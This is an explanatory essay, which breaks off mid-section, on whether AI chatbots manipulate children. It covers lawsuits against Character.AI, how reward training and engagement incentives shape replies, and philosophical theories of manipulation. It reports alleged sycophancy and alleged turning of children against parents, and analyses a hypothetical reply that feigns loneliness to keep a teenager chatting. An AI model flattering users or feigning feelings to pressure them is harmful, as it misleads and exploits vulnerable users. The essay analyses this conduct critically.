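# Whether AI chatbots manipulate their users, and how designing for engagement differs from persuasion

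## The accusation and how chatbots are trained

AI chatbots are programs that hold conversations in ordinary language. Some, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, answer questions and help with work. Others, such as those on Character.AI, play friends, partners and fictional characters. Since 2024 American parents have complained in court, before Congress and in the press that these programs manipulate the young people who use them. Mandi Furniss, a Texas mother whose family sued Character.AI, said on television in November 2025 that a chatbot had turned her autistic son "against us", and compared it to an abuser grooming a child. Fox News' *Texas mom says AI chatbot drove autistic son toward self-harm, violent behavior* also quotes her lawyer, Matthew Bergman, who said this was "what they're designed to do" rather than an accident. Character.AI declined to discuss the pending suit in detail and said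 safety was its highest priority. The family's account of the chats is an allegation, not a court's finding.

Others have made the charge in broader terms. The complaint in a Texas suit, as Tech.co's *Chatbot Told Our Child to Kill Us, Say Parents in Lawsuit* quotes it, alleges "ongoing manipulation and abuse, active isolation and encouragement", all of it meant to incite anger and violence. Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, alleged in January 2026 that Character.AI's chatbots "preyed on children", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Stated generally, the accusation is that chatbots intentionally manipulate children against their parents. That sentence contains four claims:

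1. The chatbot influenced the child.
2. The influence was manipulative in kind.
3. Someone or something intended it.
4. It was aimed at the bond between the child and the parents.

Each can be true or false separately (mostly, anyway: an influence that never happened cannot have been manipulative).

It is hard to tell whether a chatbot influenced a child, because unhappy children may seek chatbots out. The JED Foundation, an American mental-health organisation, surveyed 5,500 pupils aged 9 to 17 and found that those who turned to AI in distress reported worse mental health and more past suicidal thoughts. Its head of research, Kayla Anderson, cautioned in KJZZ's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) that the data do not show whether using AI led to poor mental health or the reverse. Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina, suspects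 that both happen. Chatterjee's *Most tweens and teens use AI for schoolwork and emotional support* (2026) reports Maheux's preliminary finding that middle-school pupils who used chatbots for companionship grew lonelier over time. This is some evidence that chatbots affect children, though it concerns loneliness, not hostility to their parents.

Not all influence is manipulation. Rational persuasion influences a person by giving them reasons they can examine and reject. A chatbot would be doing this if it told a fifteen-year-old that her phone curfew is stricter than most and gave figures she could look up. Coercion works by force, or by a threat the person could not reasonably be expected to resist. Manipulation is a third kind of influence, which gets a person to think, feel or act through a faulty process, and philosophers disagree about what makes the process faulty.

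The claim that a chatbot targets a child's bond with his parents is easy to confuse with the weaker claim that it draws him away from time with them. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, says in CBN's *AI Warning* that she never imagined AI could "form a wedge between us and our child". She also says that he wanted less time with his family because he wanted more with the chatbot. Any absorbing pastime can have that effect. To target the bond itself, the chatbot's replies would have to influence what the child thinks of his parents, and that influence would have to be their purpose rather than a side effect.

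### Who is supposed to have intended it

In written testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), a mother identified only as Doe described the "deliberate manipulation of a vulnerable child" by "the chatbot—or rather, the people programming it". Other parents first assumed that a person had written the messages. Furniss told Good Morning America (2025) that when she first read the chats, she thought a pedophile had come after her son. Another mother, whom The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) calls H, thought the same about the messages to her daughter and went to the police. A detective explained that a chatbot had generated them, and the police told her they could do nothing because there was no real person to pursue.

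There are at least three candidates for the manipulator. One is the model, the trained system that produces the words, but it is unclear whether a model can intend anything. Another is the company. Its staff do have intentions, but they could want teenagers to keep talking without wanting them to fall out with their parents, and evidence of the first intention is not automatically evidence of the second.

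People tend to forget one candidate, the user who wrote the character. As Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand* explains, users can invent a character, set its name, voice, description and greeting, and publish it for others to chat with. Suppose somebody writes a jealous boyfriend as fiction, and a lonely thirteen-year-old finds him. The writer may have intended the character to be jealous without giving any thought to the child's parents.

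### How companies build a chatbot

Sorting out these candidates requires some knowledge of where a chatbot's words come from. A chatbot is built on a language model, a very large mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word (strictly, every word fragment, or token) that might come next. Engineers train the model on enormous quantities of writing. At each point in the text, the training software compares the model's prediction with the word that actually followed, then adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make that word slightly more probable. PolitiFact's *Chatbots’ ‘friend’-like qualities draw scrutiny* describes ChatGPT's models as trained to predict one word after another. To produce a reply, the software picks a next word according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats.

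Training at this stage does not score the model's continuations for truth or kindness. The training text generally includes advice columns, textbooks, romance fiction and many arguments between teenagers and their parents, and a model can continue any of them in the same style.

After this stage, a model is still poor at conversation. Given a question, it may well respond with five more, as if continuing an exam paper. Companies therefore train it further, usually first on examples of good conversations and then on feedback. In one common method, people pick the better of two replies to the same message. A second model learns to predict their choices, so it can score any reply. The chatbot's model then generates many replies, and the training software adjusts it to make high-scoring ones more likely.

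That score is called the reward, and training adjusts the model to raise it. Instead of hired raters' scores, a company can use its users' thumbs-up clicks, another model's assessment of whether a reply follows written rules, or a prediction of how long the conversation will last. The procedure is much the same in each case. It reinforces whatever raises the chosen score, including behavior that nobody thought about when choosing it.

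Sycophancy is the standard example of an unwanted part. The term means agreeing with or flattering users beyond what the facts or their interests support. People often like to hear that they are right, so a reward built on their approval can favour replies that tell them so. Bergman used the word "sycophantic" for the design of companion platforms. A lawyer for the family of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide after months of using ChatGPT, made a similar complaint to PolitiFact: the chatbot, he said, "relentlessly validated everything that Adam said". (That is the family's allegation. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death.)

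Finally, before a conversation starts, the company gives the model written instructions, usually hidden from the user, on what to call itself, what tone to take and what to refuse. On a character platform, these can include a persona that a user wrote. The model generates each reply from the instructions, the persona and as much of the conversation as fits in its working memory. A reply that disparages a parent might therefore be partly due to the original training text, the reward, the persona or the child's own complaints ten messages earlier. A transcript shows the reply and the complaints, but usually not the other possible influences.

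### Assistants, companions and how they earn money

A general assistant, such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, is a chatbot for all sorts of tasks. A companion chatbot is one that a company sells, or a person uses, as a friend, partner or confidant, so a general assistant can also be a companion. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), a survey by Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that advises families about media, counted ChatGPT and Claude as companions whenever teenagers used them that way, even though their makers may not have designed them for it. Raine started using ChatGPT for geometry and chemistry homework in September 2024. By the following March, according to transcripts from his family, he was telling it that it was his only friend.

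General assistants earn money mainly from monthly subscriptions and from fees that businesses pay to build products on the model. Companion apps also sell subscriptions that unlock extra features. Both kinds of company track engagement, meaning how much people use a product, through measures such as minutes spent, messages sent, return visits and subscriptions kept. Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026) reports that Character.AI has about 12 million monthly users, who spend an average of 120 minutes a day on it.

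Companies can pursue engagement without changing the model. Robbie Torney, who runs AI assessments at Common Sense Media, told CBN that companion platforms the group tested sent notifications, texts or emails to users who had stayed away, with lines such as "Let's pick it up where we left it off." Ordinary scheduling software can send these messages, but it is still part of the product, and a child who receives one has no reason to care which part sent it.

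More engagement doesn't always mean more profit, though. Every reply uses computing time that the company must pay for, so under a flat monthly fee, a subscriber who chats for four hours a night is worth less than one who chats for ten minutes, if both renew. Longer use benefits the company only if it leads subscribers to renew or if the company sells advertising. Character.AI, whose users averaged two hours a day, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and said that it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. Its chief executive blamed legal, regulatory and operational troubles. In early December the company, once valued at more than $1 billion, announced a sale of its app and business that still needed a judge's approval.

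Chatbot companies also suffer when engagement falls. Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended chats in late 2025 and made other safety changes. Straight Arrow News' *Why some chatbots keep talking when they’ve stopped making sense* cites a report by the technology site 404 Media that some of the changes had made the bots less compelling and that users were leaving.

### How many teenagers use chatbots

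Most American teenagers use AI chatbots. McClain, Anderson and colleagues' *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 people aged 13 to 17 in September and October 2025, found that 64% used chatbots, including about three in ten who did so daily. Only about half of parents said that their teenager used them. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion*, published in October 2026, reports a newer survey of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17. It found that 77% of teenagers had used AI chatbots in their free time, 47% at least weekly, and that those who had used one the day before had spent about an hour on it. Yet only 11% of the teenage users said that they enjoyed it "a lot". These answers are a good reason not to assume that high engagement means people like using chatbots.

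The share who use chatbots for emotional support is much harder to estimate. Pew's figure is 12% of teenagers. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), based on a March 2026 survey, found that 37% of AI users aged 9 to 17 had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI, or about 32% of everyone that age. Chatterjee reports that in the JED Foundation's survey, 58% used chatbots for schoolwork and a similar share turned to them when sad, stressed, lonely or overwhelmed. Growth over the year may explain some of the difference between these figures, but the wording of the questions probably explains more. For example, a 15-year-old in Chatterjee's story kept asking ChatGPT whether a chemistry test would ruin his grades. He was certainly stressed, but he might not have told a survey that he used it for emotional support.

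Figures for companions need the same care. The most quoted, from Common Sense Media in 2025, is that 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion and 52% did so at least a few times a month. Those numbers are high partly because the survey defined companions broadly. Michael Robb, the organisation's head of research, told Education Week (2025) that he wondered whether some respondents had confused companions with tools like ChatGPT. The count for Character.AI alone is firmer. Infobae, citing a filing by a group of American states, reports more than 2.1 million American accounts whose owners gave an age under 18 when they registered.

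In March 2026, Common Sense Media asked children aged 9 to 17 whom they would go to first with feelings or personal problems. Only 5% said a chatbot, while 56% said a trusted adult and 32% a friend. Among those who rated their happiness at six out of ten or lower, 16% chose a chatbot.

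## What makes an influence manipulative

In *Manipulation*, Todd (2013) gives clear cases of coercion and attempted rational persuasion. A robber says "your money or your life" to a woman called Valerie, and a charity worker asks her for a donation and explains why she ought to help people in need. Todd observes that neither is trying to manipulate her. Suppose instead that a neighbour collecting for the same charity makes no threat and tells her nothing about the charity, but sighs that he had always thought she was generous, and she donates to get rid of the feeling this gives her. Most people would call that manipulation.

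Philosophers mostly agree about cases like these, but they disagree about what the neighbour did to Valerie that the charity worker didn't. Their answers lead to different verdicts on ordinary chatbot replies. In one hypothetical case, a fifteen-year-old types good night to a chatbot at eleven at night because she has a test in the morning. The chatbot replies, "You're leaving already? I'll be lonely," and she stays for another half an hour because of that reply. Several of the accounts below also require somebody who intends the influence. That requirement is a separate dispute, so for those accounts we will assume for now that a person wrote the reply.

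Most of the rival accounts appear in *The Ethics of Manipulation*, the philosopher Robert Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018, revised 2026). Two of the accounts are his own, so he is a participant in the dispute he describes.

The word "manipulation" also covers tactics that change a person's situation without influencing their state of mind. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, gives an example from the philosopher Joel Rudinow. A man called Smith wants a bed in a psychiatric clinic, but the admitting officer refuses. Smith climbs a water tower to trick the police into thinking he is suicidal. They talk him down and bring him back with a recommendation that the clinic keep him overnight. The admitting officer knows what Smith is doing but no longer has a workable way to refuse. Noggle calls tricking the police psychological manipulation and leaving the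 officer without a workable way to refuse situational manipulation. An app that hides the button for deleting an account works on the user's situation. The good-night reply works on the girl's state of mind, as do the replies that parents complain about, so psychological manipulation is the kind that needs explaining here.

### Getting around a person's reason

One old idea, that manipulation bypasses reason, fits extreme cases best. Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) retells a story about B. F. Skinner, the psychologist who studied how rewards shape behaviour. Skinner's students supposedly agreed to pay attention to him only when he stepped toward the door, and before long he was lecturing from the hallway. If the story is true, the students gave him no reason to move, and he may not have noticed that he was moving.

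Taken strictly, this account leaves out almost everything we ordinarily call manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists ten everyday tactics, including guilt trips, nagging, threats to withdraw friendship and gaslighting (making someone doubt her own judgement so that she relies on yours). None of them shuts down the target's deliberation as conditioning is supposed to. The good-night reply doesn't either, since the girl reads it, thinks about it and decides to stay.

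A more promising version defines manipulation as hidden influence. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, whose 2019 paper the encyclopedia quotes, say that the target isn't conscious of how the influence works and couldn't easily become so. This fits much of what worries people about technology, as well as some older concerns about wording. There is some evidence that patients choose an operation more often when they hear that 90% survive it than when they hear that 10% die, and presumably few of them realise that the wording made the difference. The definition also explains why manipulation seems unlike both robbery and argument. Jongepier and Klenk (2022) point out in *Online manipulation* that a robber and a persuader both need the other person to see what they are offering. By contrast, Iago, who destroys Othello by feeding his suspicions about his wife, would fail if Othello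 understood what he was doing.

Guilt trips and nagging can be manipulative without being hidden. A child who repeatedly asks for an ice cream conceals nothing. Anne Barnhill argues, in a point that Jongepier and Klenk take up, that a person can know someone is guilt-tripping her, feel guilty anyway and act on it. People also complain about manipulative advertisements that they have noticed, which would make no sense if manipulation were hidden by definition.

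Defenders of the account can reply that open pressure of this sort is mild coercion, not manipulation. Or they can reply that only the purpose has to be hidden, not the tactic, though a teenager nagging for a new phone is open about what he wants.

A fifteen-year-old can read the good-night reply and may well notice that it makes her want to stay, but she can't see why it is there. If a company had kept the line because it delays people's leaving, she would have no easy way to find out. So whether the influence counts as hidden depends partly on the company's reasons, which a transcript doesn't show.

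Counting every non-rational influence as manipulation, hidden or not, would be far too broad. Todd gives the example of a man who wears cologne on a date. He wants his date to feel attracted to him without reflecting on why, but few people would accuse him of manipulating her. Todd suspects this is because he isn't exploiting any special knowledge of her psychology, and because anyone who goes on a date knows that people try to smell nice. A stock farewell line that a chatbot sends to every user is a bit like cologne. The same line would look much worse if a user had confided the week before that she was terrified of abandoning people. There is also no settled understanding, as there is with dates, of what a companion app may do to a user at bedtime.

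There is a counterexample on the other side as well. Jongepier and Klenk borrow it from Moti Gorin: a politician who cares nothing for the environment finds that her voters do, gives them perfectly good arguments for protecting it, and wins. If she has manipulated them, she did it through their reasoning. (Not everyone will share that intuition. Cynical as she is, the voters got good arguments.)

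### Trickery

Other accounts treat manipulation as similar to deception but broader, because a manipulator may try to give someone any faulty state of mind, not only a false belief. Noggle's 1996 paper starts from the idea that there are standards for beliefs, desires and emotions. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the choice. To manipulate someone is to try to make her fall short of these standards. Barnhill adds that the shortfall is typically against the person's own interests. Claudia Mills describes the manipulator as someone who offers bad reasons disguised as good ones. Iago is the model case for all three, because he leaves Othello with false beliefs, unwarranted suspicion and unjustified jealousy.

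The good-night reply fits this account better than any other. A chatbot computes nothing in a conversation between messages, so it has no evening to spend alone. If the girl believes it will be lonely, she is mistaken, and if she knows better but feels guilty anyway, her guilt doesn't suit the situation. The same message can be manipulative from a chatbot but ordinary from a friend who really will be lonely, because he is telling her the truth and her sympathy is appropriate.

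Role-play complicates the trickery account. Someone who chooses to chat with a clingy vampire character may feel sad when the chat ends, much as she would at the end of a film, and feeling sad about fictional people is not usually a mistake. To apply the account, we have to ask whether the user is treating the character's loneliness as part of a story. If she is thirteen and chatting at midnight, even she may not know.

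Philosophers who define manipulation as inducing a faulty state of mind disagree about whose standards determine what is faulty. Noggle's early version uses the influencer's own standards. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, considers it the most significant account of its type. Others, such as Jason Hanna, say that the state of mind must be faulty in fact. A man who sincerely believes in horoscopes might frighten his sister out of taking a flight. Her fear is unwarranted, but he thinks it is justified, so by his own standards he has not manipulated her. The choice between these versions matters more than usual with chatbots. Anyone can check a transcript for false statements, but to apply the influencer's standards, one would first have to establish that the chatbot has some.

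Emotional blackmail is the standard example of manipulation that involves no false belief or disproportionate emotion. A grandfather might announce that he will sulk all through Christmas if the family spends it elsewhere. They know he will, and their dread is proportionate. Deception alone isn't enough for manipulation. Todd discusses Rudinow's example of a man at a fork in the road who deliberately sends travellers bound for Pinsk to Minsk. They have good reason to feel duped, but he doesn't seem to have manipulated them.

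### Pressure

The grandfather makes it unpleasant to refuse him. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave an early account of this kind of pressure in their 1986 book on informed consent. They describe a patient who isn't convinced he needs a drug, but whose doctor has made it clear she will be upset if he doesn't take it. He takes it to stay on good terms with her, not because she has persuaded him. Faden, Beauchamp and King call this manipulation rather than coercion because refusing would be awkward and difficult, but not overwhelmingly difficult.

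The pressure account easily covers nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail, but it fails with Iago, who puts no pressure on Othello. Most of its supporters accept this and claim only that pressure is one way to manipulate. But not all pressure is manipulative. A friend who warns that she must give the spare concert ticket to someone else by Friday is applying pressure, and nobody objects. Rudinow suggested that pressure becomes manipulative when a person aims it at a supposed weakness in the target.

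The good-night reply applies a little pressure. It can make the user feel a twinge of guilt about leaving, or worry that the chatbot will be cool with her tomorrow, though she can still close the app with one tap. The strength of the pressure depends heavily on the user. An adult with plenty of friends may feel nothing, but a teenager who regards the chatbot as her only friend has, or thinks she has, a friendship to lose.

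An obvious solution is to define manipulation as either trickery or pressure. Rudinow proposed roughly this in 1978, and several philosophers have followed him. The encyclopedia's objection is that this definition doesn't explain what the two have in common. "Manipulation" may name two unrelated things, as "jade" turned out to name two different minerals, but most philosophers would want to look further for a common feature before accepting that.

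### Two attempts at a single account

Noggle has more recently proposed that manipulation works by inducing a mistake. He defended this "Mistake Account" in a 2025 book and returns to it in *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (2026). Trickery fits the account easily, because a false belief or an unwarranted emotion is a mistake. To include pressure, he uses the philosophical notion of akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgement. A boy who thinks he shouldn't smoke, but does so because his friends are jeering, has no false beliefs but makes a mistaken choice. According to Noggle, manipulative pressure works when and because the target chooses akratically.

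On this account, the reply could manipulate the girl in two ways. She may stay because she believes that the chatbot will be lonely, or she may know that this is nonsense and still think she ought to be asleep, but stay anyway. The reply would not be manipulative if she remembered that the test was on Thursday and went on chatting because she felt like it, since she would be making no mistake.

The weak point in Noggle's theory is its claim about akrasia, which Shlomo Cohen has questioned in a book. In the ice cream example, a father who gives in at the child's eleventh request may have sensibly judged that two pounds is a fair price for a quiet afternoon. The nagging worked, and it looks like manipulation, but it is hard to find anything the father did against his better judgement. Noggle could answer that the nagging is then closer to a bad bargain than to manipulation, but that seems a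 serious concession for a theory meant to cover nagging.

Massimo Renzo's account, also from 2025, focuses on how the manipulated person is trying to reason. In his view, a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. The manipulator exploits her reasoning, so he needs it to be working. Othello, for example, reasons his way to murder from what Iago has arranged for him to see and hear.

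Unlike the other accounts, this one captures that the girl stays after the good-night reply because she is kind. Noticing that someone will be lonely and giving them a bit more of your evening is normally a good way to respond to reasons, but here it keeps her from the sleep she needs. Renzo's second clause also matters, for example if the chatbot had replied, "Please go to sleep, or I'll lie awake worrying about you." She would then go to bed, which she had reason to do, but for a reason that isn't real. On Renzo's view this still counts as manipulation, provided that somebody intended it.

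His account must specify which reasons set the standard, a difficulty that the encyclopedia raises for all views of this type. The girl has reasons based on her own judgment (the test), reasons that reflect her mood (she is enjoying herself) and reasons that her parents would cite (it's a school night). If the parents' reasons set the standard, every successful temptation starts to look like manipulation.

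### Perhaps there is no definition

Cohen thinks it was a mistake to look for a definition of manipulation. In his view, people call an influence manipulation when it is similar enough to clear cases, which are linked by the metaphor of operating a person like a machine. The metaphor is more apt when the influencer intends to work on the target in this way, gets into her head, exploits her vulnerabilities, isn't transparent, produces effects she doesn't want, or does something that doesn't fit the situation. No particular set of these features is necessary, most come in degrees, and there is no sharp line at which manipulation begins.

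The reply affects her thinking, exploits her sympathy, has a purpose that is unclear to her, and leaves her tired for a test. It is unclear whether anyone intended this. How out of place the reply is depends on the product. "I'll be lonely" would be bizarre from an app she uses for chemistry homework, but it is roughly what she might expect from a companion she set up as a devoted boyfriend. By this measure alone, the reply is less manipulative when it comes from the companion. That is an odd result, since the companion is more likely to keep her up, but the other features can outweigh this one.

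Jongepier and Klenk are sympathetic to this kind of view but don't commit to it. They quote Sophie Grace Chappell's comparison with hills and mountains: nobody can say precisely where hills stop and mountains start, but this has never prevented anyone from studying or climbing mountains. They also note a drawback, which is that if no single feature is present in every case of manipulation, no single moral reason can count against every case.

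Some philosophers still try to define manipulation. Keith Dowding and Alexandra Oprea's *Manipulation in politics and public policy* (2024) offers necessary and sufficient conditions, which they call Suitable Reason and Testimonial Honesty, and a "hypothetical disclosure test" for measuring how manipulative an influence is. Other philosophers think a definition is less urgent than it looks. Barnhill suggests identifying the feature of an influence that prompts the charge of manipulation and asking whether influence of that sort is objectionable. For the good-night reply, that feature is surely the pretended loneliness.

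| Account | Is the reply manipulative? | Why | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason, taken strictly | No | She reads it, thinks and decides | A cue that works without any thought on her part |
| Hidden influence | Partly | The words are open but their purpose may not be | A notice explaining what the line is for |
| Trickery | Yes | It produces a false belief or misplaced guilt | A sender who really will be lonely |
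| Pressure | Yes, mildly | It makes leaving feel costly | A user who doesn't care what the chatbot thinks |
| Inducing mistakes (Noggle) | Yes, in most versions | She believes something false or acts against her own judgement | A sincere change of mind about bedtime |
| Turning reasoning against reasons (Renzo) | Yes, if someone intended it | Her kindness leads her away from what she has reason to do | An author with no such aim |
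| Resemblance to clear cases (Cohen) | To a fair degree | It has several of the typical features | Fewer features, or weaker ones |

Only the strictest account rules out manipulation in the reply. The other accounts differ on which fact matters most, and so on what a parent or an investigator would have to show.

### Why manipulation is wrong

A common view among philosophers is that manipulation is wrong pro tanto, meaning that it counts against an act but can be outweighed. Hardly any philosopher thinks it is always wrong, all things considered. If an interrogator can trick a captured terrorist into revealing where the bomb is, for example, he probably should. Philosophers have several explanations of why manipulation is pro tanto wrong.

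Harm is the simplest explanation, but it can't be the whole one. The girl loses sleep and perhaps does badly in her test, and in worse cases a manipulator can lead someone into subordination or abuse. Yet some manipulation helps its target. The chatbot that pretends it will lie awake worrying gets the girl to bed on time, but most people would still prefer it to persuade her by mentioning the test.

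A second explanation is that manipulation undermines autonomy, a person's ability to live by her own judgement. Sarah Buss disagrees. She argues that the manipulated person still makes the choice, and that an autonomous person wouldn't necessarily want a life free of manipulation, since courtship is full of it. One reply is that false beliefs make it harder for people to achieve the goals they have chosen, which reduces their autonomy even if they still make their own choices. That seems right about the girl, who wanted to be awake for a test. The answer is less clear when a woman who has decided to leave a violent partner wavers, and a friend manipulates her into sticking to her decision. The friend seems to be supporting her autonomy, yet an honest method would have been better if one was available.

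A third explanation draws on Immanuel Kant, who held that people must never treat one another merely as means. Mills says that a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers", caring only whether a reason moves the person, not whether it is good. This captures why people often feel insulted when they discover they were manipulated, even if no harm came of it. Noggle's explanation, that manipulation is bad because mistakes are bad, has more trouble accounting for that reaction. But the Kantian explanation could condemn too much. If respecting people meant offering them only cool argument, comforting a friend would be suspect. In *Evaluating Manipulation*, Sunstein (2025) sees no need to choose between explanations. He argues that manipulation fails to respect people's agency and dignity, and that it also displaces the choices of the people whose lives are affected.

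Sophie Gibert rejects all of these. She argues that manipulation is not wrong in itself, and that when it is wrong, this is only because it infringes some other right. Parmer (2024), in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, replies that the important question is whether manipulation is wrong by default, and that Gibert's counterexamples come from legal advocacy, negotiation and games. People expect some manoeuvring in those activities, so they may be poor guides to a chatbot's bedtime conversations with a fifteen-year-old. Gibert's view still suggests a useful test, which is whether someone who says "it manipulated my daughter" can say what else was wrong, such as that the chatbot deceived her or used something she had confided.

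Cohen, in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, goes further and denies that manipulation is even pro tanto wrong. He calls it a "social lubricant" that helps people cooperate and get past their inhibitions where argument would be useless or worse. This is believable if "manipulation" covers every tactful white lie and every attempt to put a nervous guest at ease. If he is right, calling the good-night reply manipulation isn't enough to condemn it, though the reply may still be harmful.

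### Why children raise the stakes

Some people are easier to manipulate than others. According to the encyclopedia, less intellectually sophisticated people are at greater risk on the trickery account, and emotionally desperate people are at greater risk on the pressure account. Children have less practice than adults at spotting false claims about what a machine feels, and some of them are desperate. In Common Sense Media's March 2026 survey, unhappier children were more likely to take a personal problem to a chatbot first. Tactics such as gaslighting can also make a person easier to manipulate again, because they teach her to distrust her own judgement.

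The argument from autonomy needs some adjusting for children, because parents steer small children by non-rational means every day ("the red pyjamas or the blue ones?") and almost nobody objects. Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation, when it is wrong, violates the terms of a particular relationship. A parent is supposed to manage a child's bedtime for the child's sake, but a friend isn't supposed to invent feelings to keep her up, and neither is a product that she uses as a friend. An adult who gives in to the chatbot's reply has made one poor decision about one evening, but a thirteen-year-old may also learn from it if she is still working out how much of her time a friend can fairly ask for.

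It is not safe to infer manipulation from a child's choices alone. Sarah Skwire argued that the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller were too ready to see manipulation wherever poorer people bought things the two men thought foolish. Parents can make the same mistake. A boy who would rather talk to a chatbot than come down to dinner may be choosing badly, or avoiding an argument about his school report, without having been manipulated. To tell whether the chatbot manipulated him, someone has to look at its replies and how they influenced him.

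## The view that manipulation requires intent

So far we have assumed that a person wrote the good-night reply. Suppose instead that a model generated "You're leaving already? I'll be lonely," and the fifteen-year-old still stayed up. On the intent view, manipulation requires someone who intends to influence another person. If neither the user who wrote the character nor anyone at the company intended this, then nobody manipulated her, even though she was tired at her test.

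Many philosophers, including Renzo, define manipulation as requiring intent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes several others, including Michael Kligman and Charles Culver, who wrote in 1992 that influence becomes manipulative when its main purpose is no longer to convince someone in good faith, but to get her agreement through calculated pressure on her weak points. It is hard to see how this definition could apply to a program that never acted in good faith to begin with.

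### Why intent seems essential

Iago, the usual example of a manipulator, plants a handkerchief that Othello gave Desdemona among another man's things so that Othello will draw the wrong conclusion. Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken and colleagues, in a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, describe the stereotypical manipulator in much this way, as someone who aims at a result and adjusts his strategy as the situation unfolds. If the wind had carried the handkerchief into the other man's room, and Othello had found it and reasoned his way to the same murder, we would call this a terrible misunderstanding, because nobody had manipulated him. On the intent view, a chatbot is like the handkerchief. People can use it to manipulate others, but it can't manipulate anyone itself, because responding to users isn't the same as having a plan.

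Intent also seems to separate manipulation from accident. Pepp and colleagues imagine Daniel, who has left a destructive relationship that revolved around drinking. In a shop he sees a stranger who looks like his former partner, and he suddenly feels longing and wants to buy alcohol. The stranger's appearance has made Daniel's desires worse without giving him any reason to drink. Many accounts say manipulation does this, but the stranger hasn't manipulated him. The encyclopedia uses a physical parallel to make a point about nudges. Passengers on a packed subway car can't help bumping into each other, but Jones takes advantage of the crowding to push a rival for a job out the door just before it closes. The push might look like all the other bumps, but it differs from them because Jones did it on purpose.

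These cases show that something must separate manipulation from accident, but not that it has to be intent. Pepp and colleagues suggest that we could instead ask whether an influence's effect on people is part of why it occurs. The stranger's face affects Daniel, but that effect doesn't explain why the face looks the way it does.

The other main support for the intent view is that "manipulative" is usually an accusation. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that what the psychologist Bernard Weiner calls blame is roughly their own notion of blameworthiness together with intention. If we blame people for manipulation in this sense, then manipulation requires intention too. Jongepier and Klenk observe that the victim of a human manipulator typically knows who did it and whom to be angry with, whereas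 people who suspect an online system of manipulating them often feel confused, powerless or tired. Someone who holds the intent view could explain this difference by saying that people in the second group have nobody to resent.

We sometimes call people manipulative without blaming them much. Most parents would say that a toddler who wails because she has learned it brings her father back upstairs is manipulating him, though she is too young for elaborate plans and they wouldn't think her wicked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about people with certain personality disorders, for whom manipulation may be a habit. A theory that implied these people couldn't manipulate anyone would be hard to believe. So if manipulation requires intent, the required intent can't be very sophisticated.

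### How much intent is enough

The strictest version of this view requires a manipulator to intend to lead the other person astray. Iago meets that requirement, but it is too strict for ordinary manipulators. Michael Klenk objects in *Interpersonal Manipulation* that accounts of this kind treat a side effect as the aim. A man who texts his girlfriend that he will just sit here by himself wants her to come home. He isn't trying to make her feel unwarranted guilt, and he would be equally happy if she came home for a good reason. Similarly, a company that wants teenagers to keep chatting wants their time and has no particular use for their mistaken beliefs about loneliness. Under the strictest version, hardly any commercial influence would be manipulation.

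Some accounts instead require that the manipulator hide his intentions. Radim Belohrad says that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones, and Gregory Whitfield says that they use methods that obscure their intentions and make them deniable. This fits Iago, who poses as Othello's friend. It would also fit the good-night reply if an employee had chosen the line to keep users online, since the line expresses loneliness but its real purpose would be retention. If nobody chose it, though, there is no intention behind it to hide. The main difficulty, as with hidden influence, is open pressure such as nagging or jeering. Whitfield answers that the manipulator only needs to be able to deny his intentions plausibly, but, as the encyclopedia says, it isn't obvious that peer pressure depends on that either.

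Marcia Baron requires less. She says that manipulation has a *mens rea*, or guilty mind, consisting of "a combination of intent and recklessness". The manipulator aims to get the other person to do something, and is reckless about how she does it, showing too little concern for the other person as someone who makes their own choices. The manipulator needn't think of what she is doing as manipulation, or even be aware of her aim. On this account, a mother who wants her adult son home for Christmas and says whatever will get him there is manipulating him, even if she doesn't see it that way.

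Baron's version can count a company as manipulative when the stricter versions do not. Suppose the company's staff want more users to stay past eleven, so they let an automated test pick whichever farewell lines achieve this, and they never read the lines themselves. The staff intend to influence people, and if they know that such tests tend to select guilt trips, they are reckless about how they do it.

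Kate Manne goes further with the example of Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who show her less attention than she thinks they should. The presents make them feel guilty, and in Manne's telling it is plausible that Joan is trying to make them feel that way without consciously intending to. Anyone who thinks that manipulation requires a conscious intention can deny that Joan manipulates her relatives, but people who have a relative like Joan will probably agree with Manne. Manne also argues that people can be manipulative while consciously trying not to be. Her example is Neal, a character in David Foster Wallace's story "Good Old Neon", who tries hard to stop manipulating people and can't.

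Joan still has a motive, even if she can't see it. But if intent can be unconscious, much of the evidence for it is a pattern in behaviour. Joan gives presents to her neglectful relatives, and perhaps gives bigger ones when they visit less often. A chatbot's replies could show a similar pattern.

### Whether a chatbot could meet a thin version

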